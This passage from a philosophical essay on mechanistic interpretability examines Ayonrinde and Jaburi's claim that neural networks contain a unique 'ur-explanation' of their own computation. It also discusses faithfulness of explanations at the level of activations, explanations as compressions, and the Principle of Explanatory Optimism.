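A network's own workings might provide a fact that needs no observer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behavior, which researchers can extract and understand. They reason that training data inherit regularities from the world, so a network that generalizes well to new cases must have captured some of those regularities in its internal structure. They also argue that each network has only one "ur-explanation", their term for an idealized account of how it computes its outputs from what it has learned.

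Researchers can be right or wrong about how a network computes its outputs. An explanation $E$ is faithful to a network on inputs from a distribution $D$ to the extent that, at every layer $i$, the activations $s_i$ that $E$ predicts are close to the network's actual activations $x_i$. Matching the outputs is not enough. For example, $a(b + c)$ and $ab + ac$ are always equal, but computing them involves different intermediate steps, so at most one of these two algorithms could be faithful to a network that computes its intermediate steps explicitly.

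However, a complete copy of the network's weights also predicts every activation exactly, so it is perfectly faithful, but it explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would agree that we need something shorter. They regard explanations as compressions that help someone understand. A zip file doesn't qualify, because reading one doesn't help anyone understand what it contains. The standard for a good explanation therefore depends on who will use it, as well as on the choice of $D$ and how close a match is required.

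Their claim that the ur-explanation is unique is easiest to accept for the arithmetic itself, because a network performs one definite series of calculations on each input. But researchers want a shorter description of those calculations, and there are many to choose from, even for the tiny XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues examined.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also explicitly assume a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalizing networks learn. They argue that without it, explaining networks from the inside is intractable. The conjecture is separate from the claim that the explanations exist. A network could internalize a real regularity in a form too complicated for anyone to follow, and nobody could then say what it had internalized.

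They also allow that a network's internal explanation may be memorized answers or a collection of unreliable rules of thumb. Someone who found the explanation inside OthelloGPT might therefore find the large set of narrow rules that Mitchell suspects instead of a model of the board.
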